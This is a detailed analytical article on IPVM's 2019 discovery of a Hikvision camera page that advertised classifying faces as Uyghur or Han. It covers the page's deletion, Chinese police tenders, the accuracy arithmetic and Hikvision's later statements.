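# Hikvision's Uyghur-detecting camera: IPVM's 2019 discovery and the deleted product page

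## Hikvision, IPVM and ethnicity-detecting cameras before November 2019

On 11 November 2019 IPVM (2019), an American trade publication on video surveillance, reported that Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, had been advertising a camera that could classify people as Uyghur or Han. The Uyghurs are a mainly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of the Xinjiang region in north-west China. The Han make up more than 90 percent of the country's population. Hikvision deleted the advertisement from its Chinese website after IPVM asked about it. Chinese police had already been asking for this kind of software for almost two years, the *New York Times* had described its use that April, and IPVM had found Hikvision showing a related function in 2018.

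### Hikvision and IPVM

Hikvision is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, gives its 2020 revenue as 63.5 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and its workforce as more than 40,000. Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, wrote the report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. Hikvision and Dahua, a rival from the same city, together had over a third of the world market for security cameras in 2021, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP, 2023). Around 70 percent of Hikvision's business was in China in 2018, but it also sells widely abroad. By June 2018 it had supplied 1.2 million cameras to British organisations, including police departments and hospitals.

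Hikvision grew out of a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group with roots in military electronics. CETC is still the controlling shareholder, through a subsidiary, and Hikvision's chairman, Chen Zongnian, also directs the institute. The International Campaign for Tibet's *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet*, from December 2018, puts the holding of state-owned enterprises at a little over 42 percent, short of a majority.

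Hikvision also works for the police in Xinjiang. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a later IPVM white paper by Healy, uses contract documents and Hikvision's financial filings to describe five contracts the company signed there in 2017, worth about $275 million in total. The contracts commit Hikvision to run the systems for years as well as install them. They include cameras at all 967 mosques in Moyu County and surveillance of a detention camp in Pishan County.

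John Honovich founded IPVM in 2008, after leaving a surveillance industry whose sales claims he had come to distrust. The fullest portrait of it is McLaughlin (2022), in *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State*, written for *The Atlantic*. IPVM lives on subscriptions, more than 15,000 of them in 2022, and takes no advertising, sponsorship or consulting fees from manufacturers. Its technicians test cameras in a warehouse in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, while its reporters dig through company filings and Chinese government documents. (McLaughlin also calls Hikvision "majority-owned" by a state company, which the shareholding figures do not support.)

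IPVM does not claim to be neutral about Xinjiang. "I think it is very important that we clearly take ethical stands," Honovich told McLaughlin, though Healy said he did not regard IPVM as an advocacy organisation. Hikvision has long accused IPVM of bias. IPVM uncovered most of the documents in this case, so its conclusions deserve some care, but many of those documents came from the websites of Hikvision and Chinese public bodies, and other people can read them too.

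### How a camera sorts faces by ethnicity

Face recognition matches a face to a known person. The software turns the image of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with others computed from photographs on file, and reports a match when two are close enough. Face attribute analysis assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, bearded or clean-shaven, with or without glasses, and it can do so for someone whose photograph is not on file. Uyghur detection is attribute analysis in which one of the categories is "Uyghur".

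Manufacturers often sell face recognition and ethnicity detection together, but Healy argues that a good face recognition system does not detect ethnicity automatically, and that adding this ability takes "a separate process and a significant investment". To build an ethnicity classifier, developers collect a large number of face images, and people label each one. The software adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels, and the developers then test it on new faces. It can only output the labels it learned, so a camera trained only on sex and glasses cannot label anyone as Uyghur.

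Someone has to choose "Uyghur" as one of the categories the software can output, then collect Uyghur faces to train it. Healy estimates that this takes thousands of faces and probably thousands of hours of work. A camera maker might avoid that work by buying a finished model from another firm, but it would still have to choose to include that output in its product. A specification listing "Uyghur" is therefore stronger evidence of intent than, for example, a photograph of an ordinary Hikvision camera on a street in Xinjiang.

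Police can use attribute analysis to narrow a crowd down to the people of interest, then use face recognition to identify them. In a patent filed in July 2019 and quoted by Healy, the Chinese AI company SenseTime gave the example of a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

### Repression in Xinjiang and demand from the police

The authorities in Xinjiang have held up to a million people from mainly Muslim minorities in internment camps, according to estimates cited by a UN panel (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). China denies mass detention and describes the sites as training centres in a campaign against Islamic extremism. In an assessment published on 31 August 2022, the UN's human rights office concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and others "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (OHCHR, 2022,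 quoted in Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*). The finding covers 2017 to 2019 and possibly later, including the whole period when the camera was on show. The UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province* reports that the office also found allegations of torture and ill-treatment credible.

Demand for Uyghur detection reached well beyond Xinjiang. In 2017, the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, drafted a standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. The draft listed ethnicity as a face attribute with two permitted values, Uyghur and non-Uyghur. IPVM found the draft but no final version, so this wording may never have come into force. The ministry did publish a related national standard from the same year, which called for "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming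 any group. Such standards describe the feature as "recommended", although a supplier of the standards advised treating the word as "mandatory".

IPVM pointed out in a report of 25 November 2019 that the draft asked for an accuracy of only 70 percent. If 10 of every 10,000 people passing a camera in an eastern city are Uyghur, and the software is right 70 percent of the time about both Uyghurs and everyone else, it will flag 7 of the 10 Uyghurs and 2,997 of the other 9,990 people. Only about one alert in 430 will be correct. The proportion of Uyghurs here is hypothetical, and the draft may have meant something different by accuracy, but software with this error rate will produce mostly false alerts wherever the group it is meant to detect is small.

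IPVM expected real systems to struggle as well, based on its general testing of AI software rather than a trial of a Uyghur detector. Glasses are easy to detect because they have a definite shape and position, but software from many makers gets a person's sex wrong fairly often, and the facial differences between ethnic groups are subtler still.

The same report lists 12 government projects whose tenders, the public documents in which a buyer sets out what it wants, required Uyghur detection:

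| Date | Place | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Gansu Province | Provincial police |
| August 2018 | Nan'an District, Chongqing | City and district police |
| September 2018 | Jinyun County, Zhejiang | County procurement centre |
| December 2018 | Jingbian County, Shaanxi | County police |
| December 2018 | Chaoyang District, Beijing | District police |
| By April 2019 | Lankao County, Henan | Not named |
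| April 2019 | Huaiyuan County, Anhui | County police |
| June 2019 | Yongtai County, Fujian | County police |
| July 2019 | Zibo, Shandong | District police |
| September 2019 | Suqian, Jiangsu | Unclear |
| September 2019 | Yulin, Guangxi | Intermediate People's Court |
| October 2019 | Qingdao, Shandong | Armed police unit |

None of these places is in Xinjiang. Most of the buyers were police forces, but one was a court and another a unit of the paramilitary armed police. IPVM lists the Suqian buyer as the police of Jingbian County, which is in a different province, so that entry is probably a mistake. The Gansu tender specified automatic labelling of faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)", and the Yulin court wanted the same two ethnic categories.

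IPVM thought there were almost certainly more such projects, since tender documents do not stay online for long. But a tender proves only that a buyer asked for something. The 12 documents do not identify who supplied the software or establish that it worked once installed.

Evidence of actual use came in April 2019, when Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* described a system of cameras that picked out Uyghurs by their appearance and kept searchable records of their movements. According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, he had spoken to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, procurement documents and company advertising. In Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River, the authorities had run software that checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghur. That figure may count the same resident many times, and it does not show how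 many Uyghurs the software identified.

Mozur also reported that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. His count and IPVM's may well overlap, so adding them could lead to double counting. Both include Shaanxi, where police wanted cameras that could identify "Uighur/non-Uighur attributes". Experts told the paper that this was the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling. The article named five companies that had worked on the technology: Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision.

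### The Mount Tai video

A video on the website of Hikvision's 2018 AI Cloud World Summit included a shot in which the company's software had labelled a person as an "ethnic minority". The video was about Hikvision cameras on Mount Tai, a pilgrimage mountain in eastern China, which could follow particular visitors and report where each had last appeared. (The International Campaign for Tibet identifies the mountain as Wutai Shan, which is sacred to Buddhists.) According to Hikvision (2018), the summit took place in Hangzhou on 30 and 31 March and had more than 2,000 participants, with Microsoft and Intel among the partners attending.

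Honovich noticed the label and published an article about it on 8 May 2018. Hikvision had not marketed the function, and Healy believes the company showed it by accident. Security Today, another trade publication, reported in *AI, Racial Profiling Put Credibility at Risk* (2018) that the reference to ethnic minorities had since disappeared from the video, though somebody had saved the original first. Hikvision's American press office did not answer when Security Today asked about the change, and a corporate spokesperson declined to comment. In 2019, the *Times* reported that Hikvision had begun phasing out the function in 2018.

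The label in the video was broader than the one in the 2017 draft standard. China officially recognises 55 ethnic minorities, so "ethnic minority" could apply to a Tibetan, a Mongol or a Hui as well as a Uyghur. Software that gives only this label cannot single out Uyghurs. To make it do so, a developer would need images labelled as Uyghur. The video is therefore good evidence that Hikvision had software for sorting people by ethnicity by March 2018, but it is no evidence that the company had a Uyghur detector.

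IPVM wrote at the time that Hikvision was "the only manufacturer we have seen offering" ethnicity analytics for video surveillance. Other companies were already working on the technology, but not publicly. According to a confidential report by the telecommunications company Huawei, dated 8 January 2018, a "Uyghur alarm" in Megvii's face recognition system had passed a test on Huawei equipment. IPVM did not find that report until 2020. In July 2018, Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly applied for a patent on a system that would classify passers-by as Han or Uyghur.

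### The Entity List decision

A month before IPVM's discovery, the US government restricted exports to Hikvision. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added 28 organisations to the list of those that may receive American goods and technology only under special licence. Twenty were public bodies in Xinjiang, nearly all of them police bureaus, and the other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. The rule took effect on 9 October 2019, and under it the department would refuse licences for most products by default.

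A committee of officials from several departments made the decision. Its reason was that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The committee held that the public bodies were engaging in conduct contrary to American foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling it. The legal test was "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, which is a much lower standard than criminal courts require. Hikvision objected that the decision had no factual basis. The committee's published reasons contain no separate findings about Hikvision and do not mention ethnicity detection.

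## What the product page said and how it was removed

IPVM based its case on one long Chinese sentence in the description of a camera, model DS-2CD7A2XYZ-JM/RX, on the Chinese version of Hikvision's website. Charles Rollet, who wrote IPVM's article, published an English translation. IPVM's June 2020 follow-up, *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, also prints the original, so readers of Chinese can check the translation.

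### The description, phrase by phrase

| Chinese | Close translation |
|---|---|
| 支持分析人员目标的性别属性(男、女) | Can analyse the sex of people in view (male, female) |
| 支持分析人员目标的种族属性(如维族、汉族) | Can analyse their race or ethnicity (such as Uyghur, Han) |
| 以及人种肤色属性(如白人、黄种人、黑人) | and their racial skin colour (such as white, yellow, black) |
| 支持分析人员是否戴眼镜、是否戴口罩、是否戴帽子、是否蓄胡子 | Can analyse whether they wear glasses, a mask or a hat, and whether they have a beard |
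| 识别准确率均不低于90% | Accuracy is at least 90% for each |

IPVM translated the most important word correctly. 维族 is an everyday short form of the Uyghurs' full Chinese name and cannot refer to any other group. The page gives it as an example of 种族, which usually means "race", whereas Chinese officials use a different word, 民族, for the country's recognised ethnic groups. But both of the page's examples are recognised ethnic groups, so "ethnicity" is a fair translation.

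IPVM's phrase "target personnel" is more misleading, because it sounds like a list of suspects. In Chinese writing on computer vision, 目标 ("target") is the ordinary word for anything the software detects in an image, and 人员 specifies a person, so Hikvision was offering to analyse everybody the camera detected.

The software was supposed to label skin colour separately from ethnicity, so the same person could be both "yellow" and "Han". The Uyghur label was therefore not just a by-product of sorting people by colour. Labels for glasses, masks, hats and beards help police search footage for someone a witness has described. But Healy cites reports that in Xinjiang, a full beard can be enough for the authorities to suspect a Uyghur of terrorist leanings.

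The translation also omits the word 均 ("in each case") from the last phrase. Hikvision was claiming at least 90 percent for each attribute, including ethnicity. Without 均, a reader could take 90 percent as an average across all the attributes, with good results on glasses making up for poor ones on ethnicity.

### April to November 2019

The page had a "last updated" date in April 2019, and Google's search results showed the same date. IPVM (2019) took this as the date Google first indexed the page and concluded that it had been online for seven months.

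The two dates may not be independent, because Google may have taken its date from Hikvision's page. In a post for website owners, Google (2019) explained that the dates in its results are estimates of when a page was published or significantly updated, based partly on any prominent date on the page. The camera could also have been on the site before that date, and Hikvision's staff could have changed the wording later without updating it. The Uyghur wording most likely dates from April, but neither date proves this.

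If that is right, the timing was awkward for Hikvision, because in the same month the company disclosed that it had "recently commissioned an internal review" of the human rights issues around its work in Xinjiang, and the *New York Times* named it in the article on ethnic profiling.

The firmest date comes from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of web pages. Healy's 2022 white paper links to a copy of the product page whose address contains the number 20191107042500. These digits give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of the copy, according to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*. The copy dates from 04:25 UTC on 7 November 2019, so the page was still online four weeks after the United States added Hikvision to the Entity List.

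The number does not identify who saved the page. Anyone can save a page to the Wayback Machine, and automated programs also do so. The date is consistent with a reporter saving the page before asking the company about it, as a careful reporter would.

According to Eltgroth's *Best Evidence and the Wayback Machine* (2009), an American court considering such a copy would need to know whether the evidence matches the page stored on the Archive's server and, if necessary, whether the original accurately represented what the site's owner had put there. Readers could check the match from the day Rollet published, when he shared a link to an archived copy, as Boing Boing's *Ethnicity detection camera* (2019) noted. (Boing Boing also described an image as a Hikvision advertisement, but IPVM had apparently made it to illustrate the article.) The page's address is on Hikvision's own domain. An intruder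 or a careless contractor could in theory have added the Uyghur wording, but Hikvision offered IPVM no such explanation.

When part of an archived page is missing, the Wayback Machine may fill the gap with a copy from another date or from the live site. This matters more for pictures and links than for a line of text. A site's owner can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude old pages, although the Archive does not promise to agree.

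IPVM contacted Hikvision "last Friday", according to the article. Healy's list of publications dates the article to Monday 11 November, so the inquiry was apparently on 8 November, the day after the capture. Hikvision then deleted the page. IPVM does not say exactly when, but it must have been before the article was published on Monday. Rollet then asked why Hikvision had removed the page and received no answer. IPVM's accounts of the response to its first question differ slightly. In the original article, Hikvision "declined to comment" on the camera, while in the 2020 follow-up it did not respond at all.

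After the deletion, the old link led to an error message. This shows only that the page was no longer at that address, and web pages often disappear for routine reasons. IPVM did not report whether the pages for similar cameras still worked, which would have helped to rule out a wider fault. But the page had apparently been up for seven months and disappeared within three days of a reporter's question, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

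IPVM called the deletion a cover-up. The best innocent explanation is that the page was outdated or wrong, and the inquiry led someone to notice and remove it. But Hikvision could then have corrected one phrase and kept the rest of the page, or told IPVM about the mistake. It told IPVM nothing about the camera, though it did offer that sort of explanation in another case a few months later. IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* describes how the company removed a map showing a research centre in Xinjiang after IPVM asked about it, then said it had "corrected" its website. The deletion is good evidence that Hikvision did not want the page seen, but it does not establish whether the description was true.

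### Did the camera recognise only two groups?

IPVM wrote that Hikvision's software "only categorizes 2" of China's ethnic groups, the largest and the most persecuted. The Chinese text does not support "only", because the two names follow 如 ("such as"), which normally introduces examples. Hikvision used this word for ethnicity and skin colour but not for sex, where it listed both options. Read strictly, the text means that the software could recognise other ethnic groups too.

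But the writer may have used "such as" loosely. The phrase also introduces "white, yellow, black", the three categories in a traditional, crude division of humanity by colour. If that list is complete, the list of ethnic groups may be too.

Evidence from outside the page also supports IPVM's reading. The Gansu and Yulin tenders specified only two categories, Han and Uyghur. Healy argues that "ethnicity" in Chinese police specifications generally means "Uyghur". He cites Bresee, a Chinese face recognition company that once explained on its website that the ethnicity field in such systems was for tracking Uyghurs. Hikvision knew these specifications well, since it co-wrote at least three surveillance standards that include ethnicity, one of them national.

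So IPVM may well have been right about the software, but it stated an inference as though it were in the text. Its main accusation does not depend on this point, because a camera that could also identify Tibetans or Hui would threaten Uyghurs just as much, and more people besides.

A writer looking for a typical example would have had little reason to choose the Uyghurs, since the Zhuang are China's largest minority. One possible reason for the choice is that many Uyghurs look more different from the Han than most Zhuang do, which would make them easier for software to distinguish. The other is that Chinese police were asking for Uyghur detection by name.

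### What 90 percent accuracy would mean

Hikvision's description of the attributes does not define accuracy or explain how it was measured. If accuracy means the share of all faces that the software labels correctly, the figure could be worthless. In a city where 1 percent of people are Uyghur and the rest are Han, a program that labelled everyone as Han would be 99 percent accurate without identifying any Uyghurs.

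A more useful interpretation, as with the draft standard, is that the software is equally accurate for Uyghurs and everyone else. If 100,000 people walked past the camera and 1,000 of them were Uyghur, software with 90 percent accuracy would flag 900 of the Uyghurs and wrongly flag 9,900 other people. Only about 8 percent of the 10,800 people flagged would be Uyghur.

If *p* is the proportion of Uyghurs in the crowd and *a* is the accuracy for both groups, the share of flags that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). The table applies this formula to 100,000 faces. The second row uses the 70 percent accuracy in the 2017 draft standard. The last row uses a crowd that is about 80 percent Uyghur, like the population of Aksu, a part of Xinjiang, according to Healy.

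| Uyghurs in the crowd | Accuracy | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 70% | 700 | 29,700 | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 72,000 | 2,000 | 97% |

The same camera's flags are nearly always correct in Aksu but nearly always wrong in the city with few Uyghurs. Even in Aksu, though, the flags would do little to narrow a search, because the camera would flag almost three-quarters of the people who passed.

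The police in the other city could still find the camera useful, even at 8 percent, because it would cut 100,000 faces to 10,800 while keeping nine-tenths of the Uyghurs. The false flags would probably not be spread evenly. If the software mistakes a Han woman for a Uyghur once, other cameras that use it are likely to do the same, and she may come under suspicion wherever she goes.

Better software would reduce this harm to people who are not Uyghur, but it would not help Uyghurs, because the camera would find more of them.

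### From a product page to a working camera

The page is strong evidence that Hikvision was offering Uyghur detection to Chinese buyers in 2019, since manufacturers generally list a function because they hope to sell it. It is also fairly good evidence that Hikvision had software to do the job. It is not evidence that anyone bought the camera or switched the function on. Rollet's article does not identify a customer, a contract or a place where police had installed this model. The 90 percent figure came from Hikvision, and IPVM did not test the camera.

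IPVM also went beyond the product description when it wrote that the technology allows China to "automatically track" Uyghurs. The sentence about attributes describes only labelling a face in front of the camera. To follow someone across a city, the police would also need to match that face between cameras and store the results. Hikvision could supply this too, as its Mount Tai video had shown the year before, but tracking would depend on the whole system and the people running it.

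Hikvision's wording may be a stock phrase. In Healy's English version, the Yulin court's tender required the system to "support the facial attributes of the analyst's objectives (Uyghur, Han)". A translation program might well produce "analyst's objectives" from 分析人员目标, the characters Hikvision used for analysing people in view. If the tender's Chinese text does match, the court may have copied its requirements from a manufacturer's specification, or both texts may have drawn on a common template.

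A common template would help Hikvision's defence a little, because a copywriter could have pasted in a line that buyers wanted to see without checking what the camera could do. It would also mean that the Uyghur category was so routine in the industry that nobody thought to remove it.

When IPVM published its article, it had found no other camera model, from Hikvision or any other Chinese manufacturer, whose maker openly listed Uyghur recognition. Rollet suspected that companies were leaving the function out of their public material because it was so sensitive, but in November 2019 he couldn't rule out that such cameras were rare. Healy told the Uyghur Tribunal that IPVM later found documents from Huawei, Megvii, Alibaba, Dahua, Uniview, Tiandy and Kingsoft that described Uyghur detection. Several were guides for software developers, and one was Huawei's confidential report on the "Uyghur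 alarm", which fits Rollet's suspicion that the technology was more common than the advertising suggested.

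## How the press, campaigners and Hikvision responded

In the comments beneath its article, IPVM wrote that neither it nor Hikvision had expected the story to go viral among China specialists on Twitter. It attributed the interest partly to timing. Five weeks earlier, the United States had added Hikvision to the Entity List over abuses against Uyghurs, the group the camera was supposed to recognise.

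### Critics in November 2019

Maya Wang, senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch, told IPVM that Uyghur detection went well beyond racial profiling or prejudice because it used automated technology to target one group "for the purpose of persecution". Racial profiling usually means that police treat members of a group as likelier suspects when investigating crimes. In Xinjiang, the authorities were detaining people for ordinary religious practice, so the label "Uyghur" could bring someone to police attention even when there was no crime to investigate.

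The *Telegraph* reported the story on about 12 November and connected it to British hospitals. The British privacy group Big Brother Watch reused the newspaper's headline for a post, *Chinese CCTV firm Hikvision used by NHS offers racial profiling* (2019), which quotes the group's director, Silkie Carlo. She called the development of cameras that pick people out by ethnicity, race and gender "unthinkably dangerous". Her objection is much broader than Wang's, which depends on what the Chinese state was doing to the Uyghurs. It would also cover a camera in a British shop that sorted customers by sex.

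The headline combined two true statements in a way that could mislead a hurried reader. The NHS used Hikvision cameras, and Hikvision had advertised ethnicity detection, but IPVM had found the advertisement only on the Chinese website. Nobody had shown that a camera in a British hospital could detect ethnicity. The British argument about Hikvision had also begun before the story. The Intercept (2019) had reported in April that politicians wanted an embargo on further purchases, because of Xinjiang and because they feared that Chinese intelligence agencies could tap into the cameras.

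On Twitter, Big Brother Watch called Hikvision "a morally bankrupt company" and said it had asked for a meeting. It repeated the phrase after IPVM reported that Ireland's new children's hospital had chosen Hikvision. IPVM's *UK Big Brother Watch* (2019) describes Britain as Hikvision's strongest Western market, with loyal support among installers. Benedict Evans, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also commented on the camera story in his newsletter, which had 125,000 readers. IPVM disagreed with his comments and argued that Western countries should consider outlawing technology meant to automate racial profiling.

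The Security Industry Association (SIA), the main American trade group, counted Hikvision as a member but did not respond to IPVM about the camera. When asked about Hikvision's membership, it said only that it would probably issue a statement if its board ever decided to review a member. A week earlier, when prosecutors charged another member, Aventura Technologies, the SIA had quickly announced a review and deleted the firm's profile from its website.

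The office of Tony Porter, Britain's Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told IPVM that he was "not available to provide a comment on this". In June he had sat beside senior Hikvision officials at a company marketing event in London. IPVM took this as official backing for Hikvision. One panel is weak evidence of that, but it did show that the holder of the country's most senior post on surveillance cameras was willing to appear in public with the company.

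Beneath the original article, a supplier of rebranded Hikvision equipment commented that critics had exaggerated the company's security flaws and state subsidies, but that he could not defend its human rights record and might have to phase its products out. He was one anonymous commenter on a site critical of Hikvision, so his view may not have been typical of the company's sellers. Hikvision could also afford to lose such customers. IPVM put the American share of Hikvision's revenue at about 5 percent and estimated that the company made as much money in China in a week as in Britain in a year.

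### The picture that was not Hikvision's

IPVM's staff made the image that many people saw with the story, as an illustration for their article, and put IPVM's name on it. A reporter for *The Verge*, an American technology site, posted it on Twitter and wrongly described it as a "marketing image from Hikvision". Users retweeted the post more than 1,000 times. Boing Boing ran the picture with a comment by the journalist James Vincent that it "speaks volumes about the brutal simplicity of the techno-surveillance state".

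IPVM removed the graphic from its article and sent corrections to the people spreading it. Boing Boing still calls the graphic an ad in its post.

A second mistake was that IPVM's illustrations at first showed a Hui man, a member of another mainly Muslim minority in China. IPVM replaced the pictures once it learned of the error.

Neither mistake weakens the evidence about the camera, which comes from Hikvision's text and the archived copy of the page. But they do rule out any argument based on how the graphic looks, such as the claim that Hikvision was boasting about ethnic sorting in glossy advertising. Hikvision had published one line about it in a long technical description. The picture of the Hui man also shows a practical problem with ethnicity detection. If someone labelling the training images confuses a Hui face with a Uyghur one, the camera will make the same mistake.

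### Hikvision's statements about the function, 2019 to 2022

Hikvision made no public comment on the camera in November 2019. It first addressed the subject in July 2020, when the Danish newspaper *Politiken* asked about IPVM's article. In the original statement, which IPVM obtained, Hikvision said that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group", that it had removed the function through a firmware update, and that current products no longer offered it.

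Hikvision did not make clear which function its statement referred to. The product page named Uyghurs and Han, but the software in the 2018 Mount Tai video labelled a person only as an "ethnic minority", which fits the statement's phrase "not focused on any single ethnic group" much better. IPVM pointed out that if Hikvision was referring to the older function, its statement left open whether it still sold Uyghur detection. Karl Erik Traberg, the company's communications director, declined to clarify.

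Other readers took the statement to cover both functions. Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software* reported that the update had removed the capability that "allegedly detected Uyghurs", although Hikvision had not mentioned Uyghurs.

Hikvision also said that the *New York Times* had already reported the removal in April 2019. But the *Times* had reported only that the company "began phasing it out" in 2018, citing an unnamed person. Healy later wrote that Hikvision itself had told the *Times* this, which the newspaper's wording does not support. Citing the article added nothing to Hikvision's own statement, because a company should know better than an anonymous source what it has done to its cameras.

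In May 2021 Hikvision gave the BBC a different answer, this time about the product page. The company said the details on its website were incorrect and had been "uploaded online without appropriate review", according to RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), a republished BBC report. It added that it did not sell a minority recognition function or have one in its product range.

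In this statement, Hikvision accepted that the details had been on its website and blamed poor checking, so there is no longer much reason to suspect that the copy was forged or that an intruder had posted the details. IPVM objected that the new explanation did not fit well with Hikvision's admission the previous year that a minority function had existed. Both could be true if Hikvision had removed a general minority function and someone later described a camera incorrectly, but that person would have had to name the Uyghurs by mistake, which seems unlikely.

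The Chinese embassy in London went further than Hikvision, telling the BBC that facial recognition technology with Uyghur analytics did not exist. That is hard to believe, given Huawei's report that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed a test and the fact that police had requested the feature in tenders.

In December 2022, Hikvision gave a date for the removal. Big Brother Watch had found a brochure on Hikvision's website that offered European customers optional software for profiling people by "gender, race/ethnicity, age", supposedly from a British start-up, FaiceTech. The Guardian's *Chinese security firm advertises ethnicity recognition technology while facing UK ban* (2022) reports that Hikvision removed the brochure after the newspaper asked about it. FaiceTech denied ever working with Hikvision and said Hikvision had published the brochure without its knowledge or consent.

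Hikvision told the newspaper that its partners had built the software independently, and that it had never sold this capability in Britain. It also mentioned "a separate recognition function" of its own, which it again said did not focus on any single ethnic group and which a firmware update had removed in 2018. The *Times* had described a process that began in 2018, but Hikvision was now saying it had finished that year. On Hikvision's account, the function was therefore already gone by April 2019, the date on the product page. Big Brother Watch's *Chinese state-owned surveillance company launches sinister ethnicity recognition tech* (2022) overstated the case in its title, since the brochure advertised another firm's software and there was no evidence of a launch.

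### The argument that a supplier does not control use

Hikvision has also made a more general defence. In 2019, after Reuters reported on its projects in Xinjiang, the company said it did not know "where and how" its products were sold or used, according to Healy. This argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary cameras. Hikvision sells through distributors and installers, so it may never meet the customer, and it says it cannot access a device without the user's authorisation. The same model can be used in a car park or a prison yard. One commenter on IPVM's article compared Hikvision to the gun maker Remington, which he did not hold responsible for deaths caused by its weapons.

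Fraser Sampson, who succeeded Porter as Britain's commissioner in March 2021, questioned Hikvision about its defence that summer. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended banning the company from Britain over its cameras in Xinjiang's internment camps, and Hikvision had written to its British partners calling the finding "unsubstantiated". IPVM's *Hikvision Refuses UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner Inquiries On Human Rights Abuses* (2021) reproduces much of the exchange that followed. On 16 July Sampson asked Hikvision whether the camps had used its cameras, whether it had known, and whether it accepted that crimes were being committed against the Uyghurs.

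Hikvision first offered Sampson a meeting, but he wanted a written answer first. The company then replied that it did not control its devices once installers had them and that "operational matters are not within our remit". It said it was "not a competent arbiter" of whether there were crimes against the Uyghurs. It did not answer most of his other questions, saying that public answers to narrow questions tend to lead to "a kangaroo trial by media".

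Sampson disputed this, citing contracts in which Hikvision had agreed to run the Xinjiang systems itself, in one case until 2040. Healy records that Sampson called this "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement", in which operations were expressly part of the company's job. Hikvision refused to discuss its work in Xinjiang at an open meeting, saying the information was commercially confidential.

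That is a good answer for the five Xinjiang projects, but it doesn't apply to the camera on the product page, since no document places that model in any of them. The better reply for the camera is that Hikvision controls which labels its software can produce, even if it may not control where a camera goes. Healy explains that an ethnicity label requires separate work, and a gun has no setting for the ethnicity of its target. If the page was accurate, Hikvision had built the objectionable use into the product before it reached any customer.

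Another commenter asked whether the company had any choice, given what the Chinese government might do to executives who refused. Hikvision did not make that argument to Sampson, but it had come close in a call on 10 May 2019. According to IPVM's *Hikvision: In China, We Obey PRC Human Rights Law*, the company said that regions interpret human rights differently and that it had to obey the laws of countries such as China. Compulsion would be a serious defence if there were evidence of it, but Hikvision did more than follow instructions, since it helped write three of the surveillance standards that call for ethnicity data.

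On 13 December 2024, Reuters (2024) reported a stock exchange filing in which Hikvision said its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang had ended. Sampson's point about operations therefore applies to the years before that date, but the argument about design is unaffected.

### The Prosper review

Hikvision's main evidence of good faith is a review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues and former UN war crimes prosecutor. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) dates his appointment to January 2019. IPVM gives May, but Hikvision disclosed in April that it had commissioned a review, so January is more likely.

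Hikvision has published one sentence of Prosper's findings, in a report released in April 2021. According to that sentence, his team did not find that the company had entered the five Xinjiang projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", had knowingly or intentionally committed abuses itself, or had "acted in willful disregard".

The sentence concerns Hikvision's state of mind, not whether abuses took place or whether the company's equipment contributed to them. IPVM argued that it "effectively admits" abuses because it does not deny them. That goes too far, since a lawyer asked about intent may just have answered the question. A stronger objection is that neither Hikvision nor the law firm has published the evidence or the reasoning, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

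More of the findings emerged in 2023 in a leaked recording of a talk Prosper gave that March to Hikvision's Australian partners near Sydney. He said the company had bid for about 15 projects in Xinjiang and won five. He also said his team had received some 15,000 pages of documents and read about 5,000 of them line by line. The contract for Moyu County worried him most, and he said he had told Hikvision, "This is a problem." The contract identified Uyghurs as a group and called for surveillance of religious facilities.

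Axios quotes Prosper giving a mixed verdict. He recalled telling Hikvision, "We're not going to absolve the company," but also said his team did not think it was responsible, only that it had missed "some flags you should have looked at". The published sentence includes the part that favours Hikvision but omits the warning. The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) wrongly presents the talk as an admission of complicity.

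Prosper attributed the missed warnings to a "blind spot", saying that Chinese companies had heard about terrorism in Xinjiang but not about foreign complaints of abuse. The Intercept answered that Hikvision, in its own 2019 report, mentioned numerous reports linking video surveillance to human rights violations and said it read each one seriously. But Hikvision signed the contracts in 2017, so Prosper could still be right that it didn't know about the foreign criticism then. It is harder to see how the company could have missed what was in the contracts. The Moyu documents described a county that was about 97 percent Uyghur and specified cameras for its mosques and for a detention camp.

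He also said that Hikvision had built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government meant to use them. Axios noted that he offered no documents to support this claim, and the long operating periods in the contracts are evidence against it.
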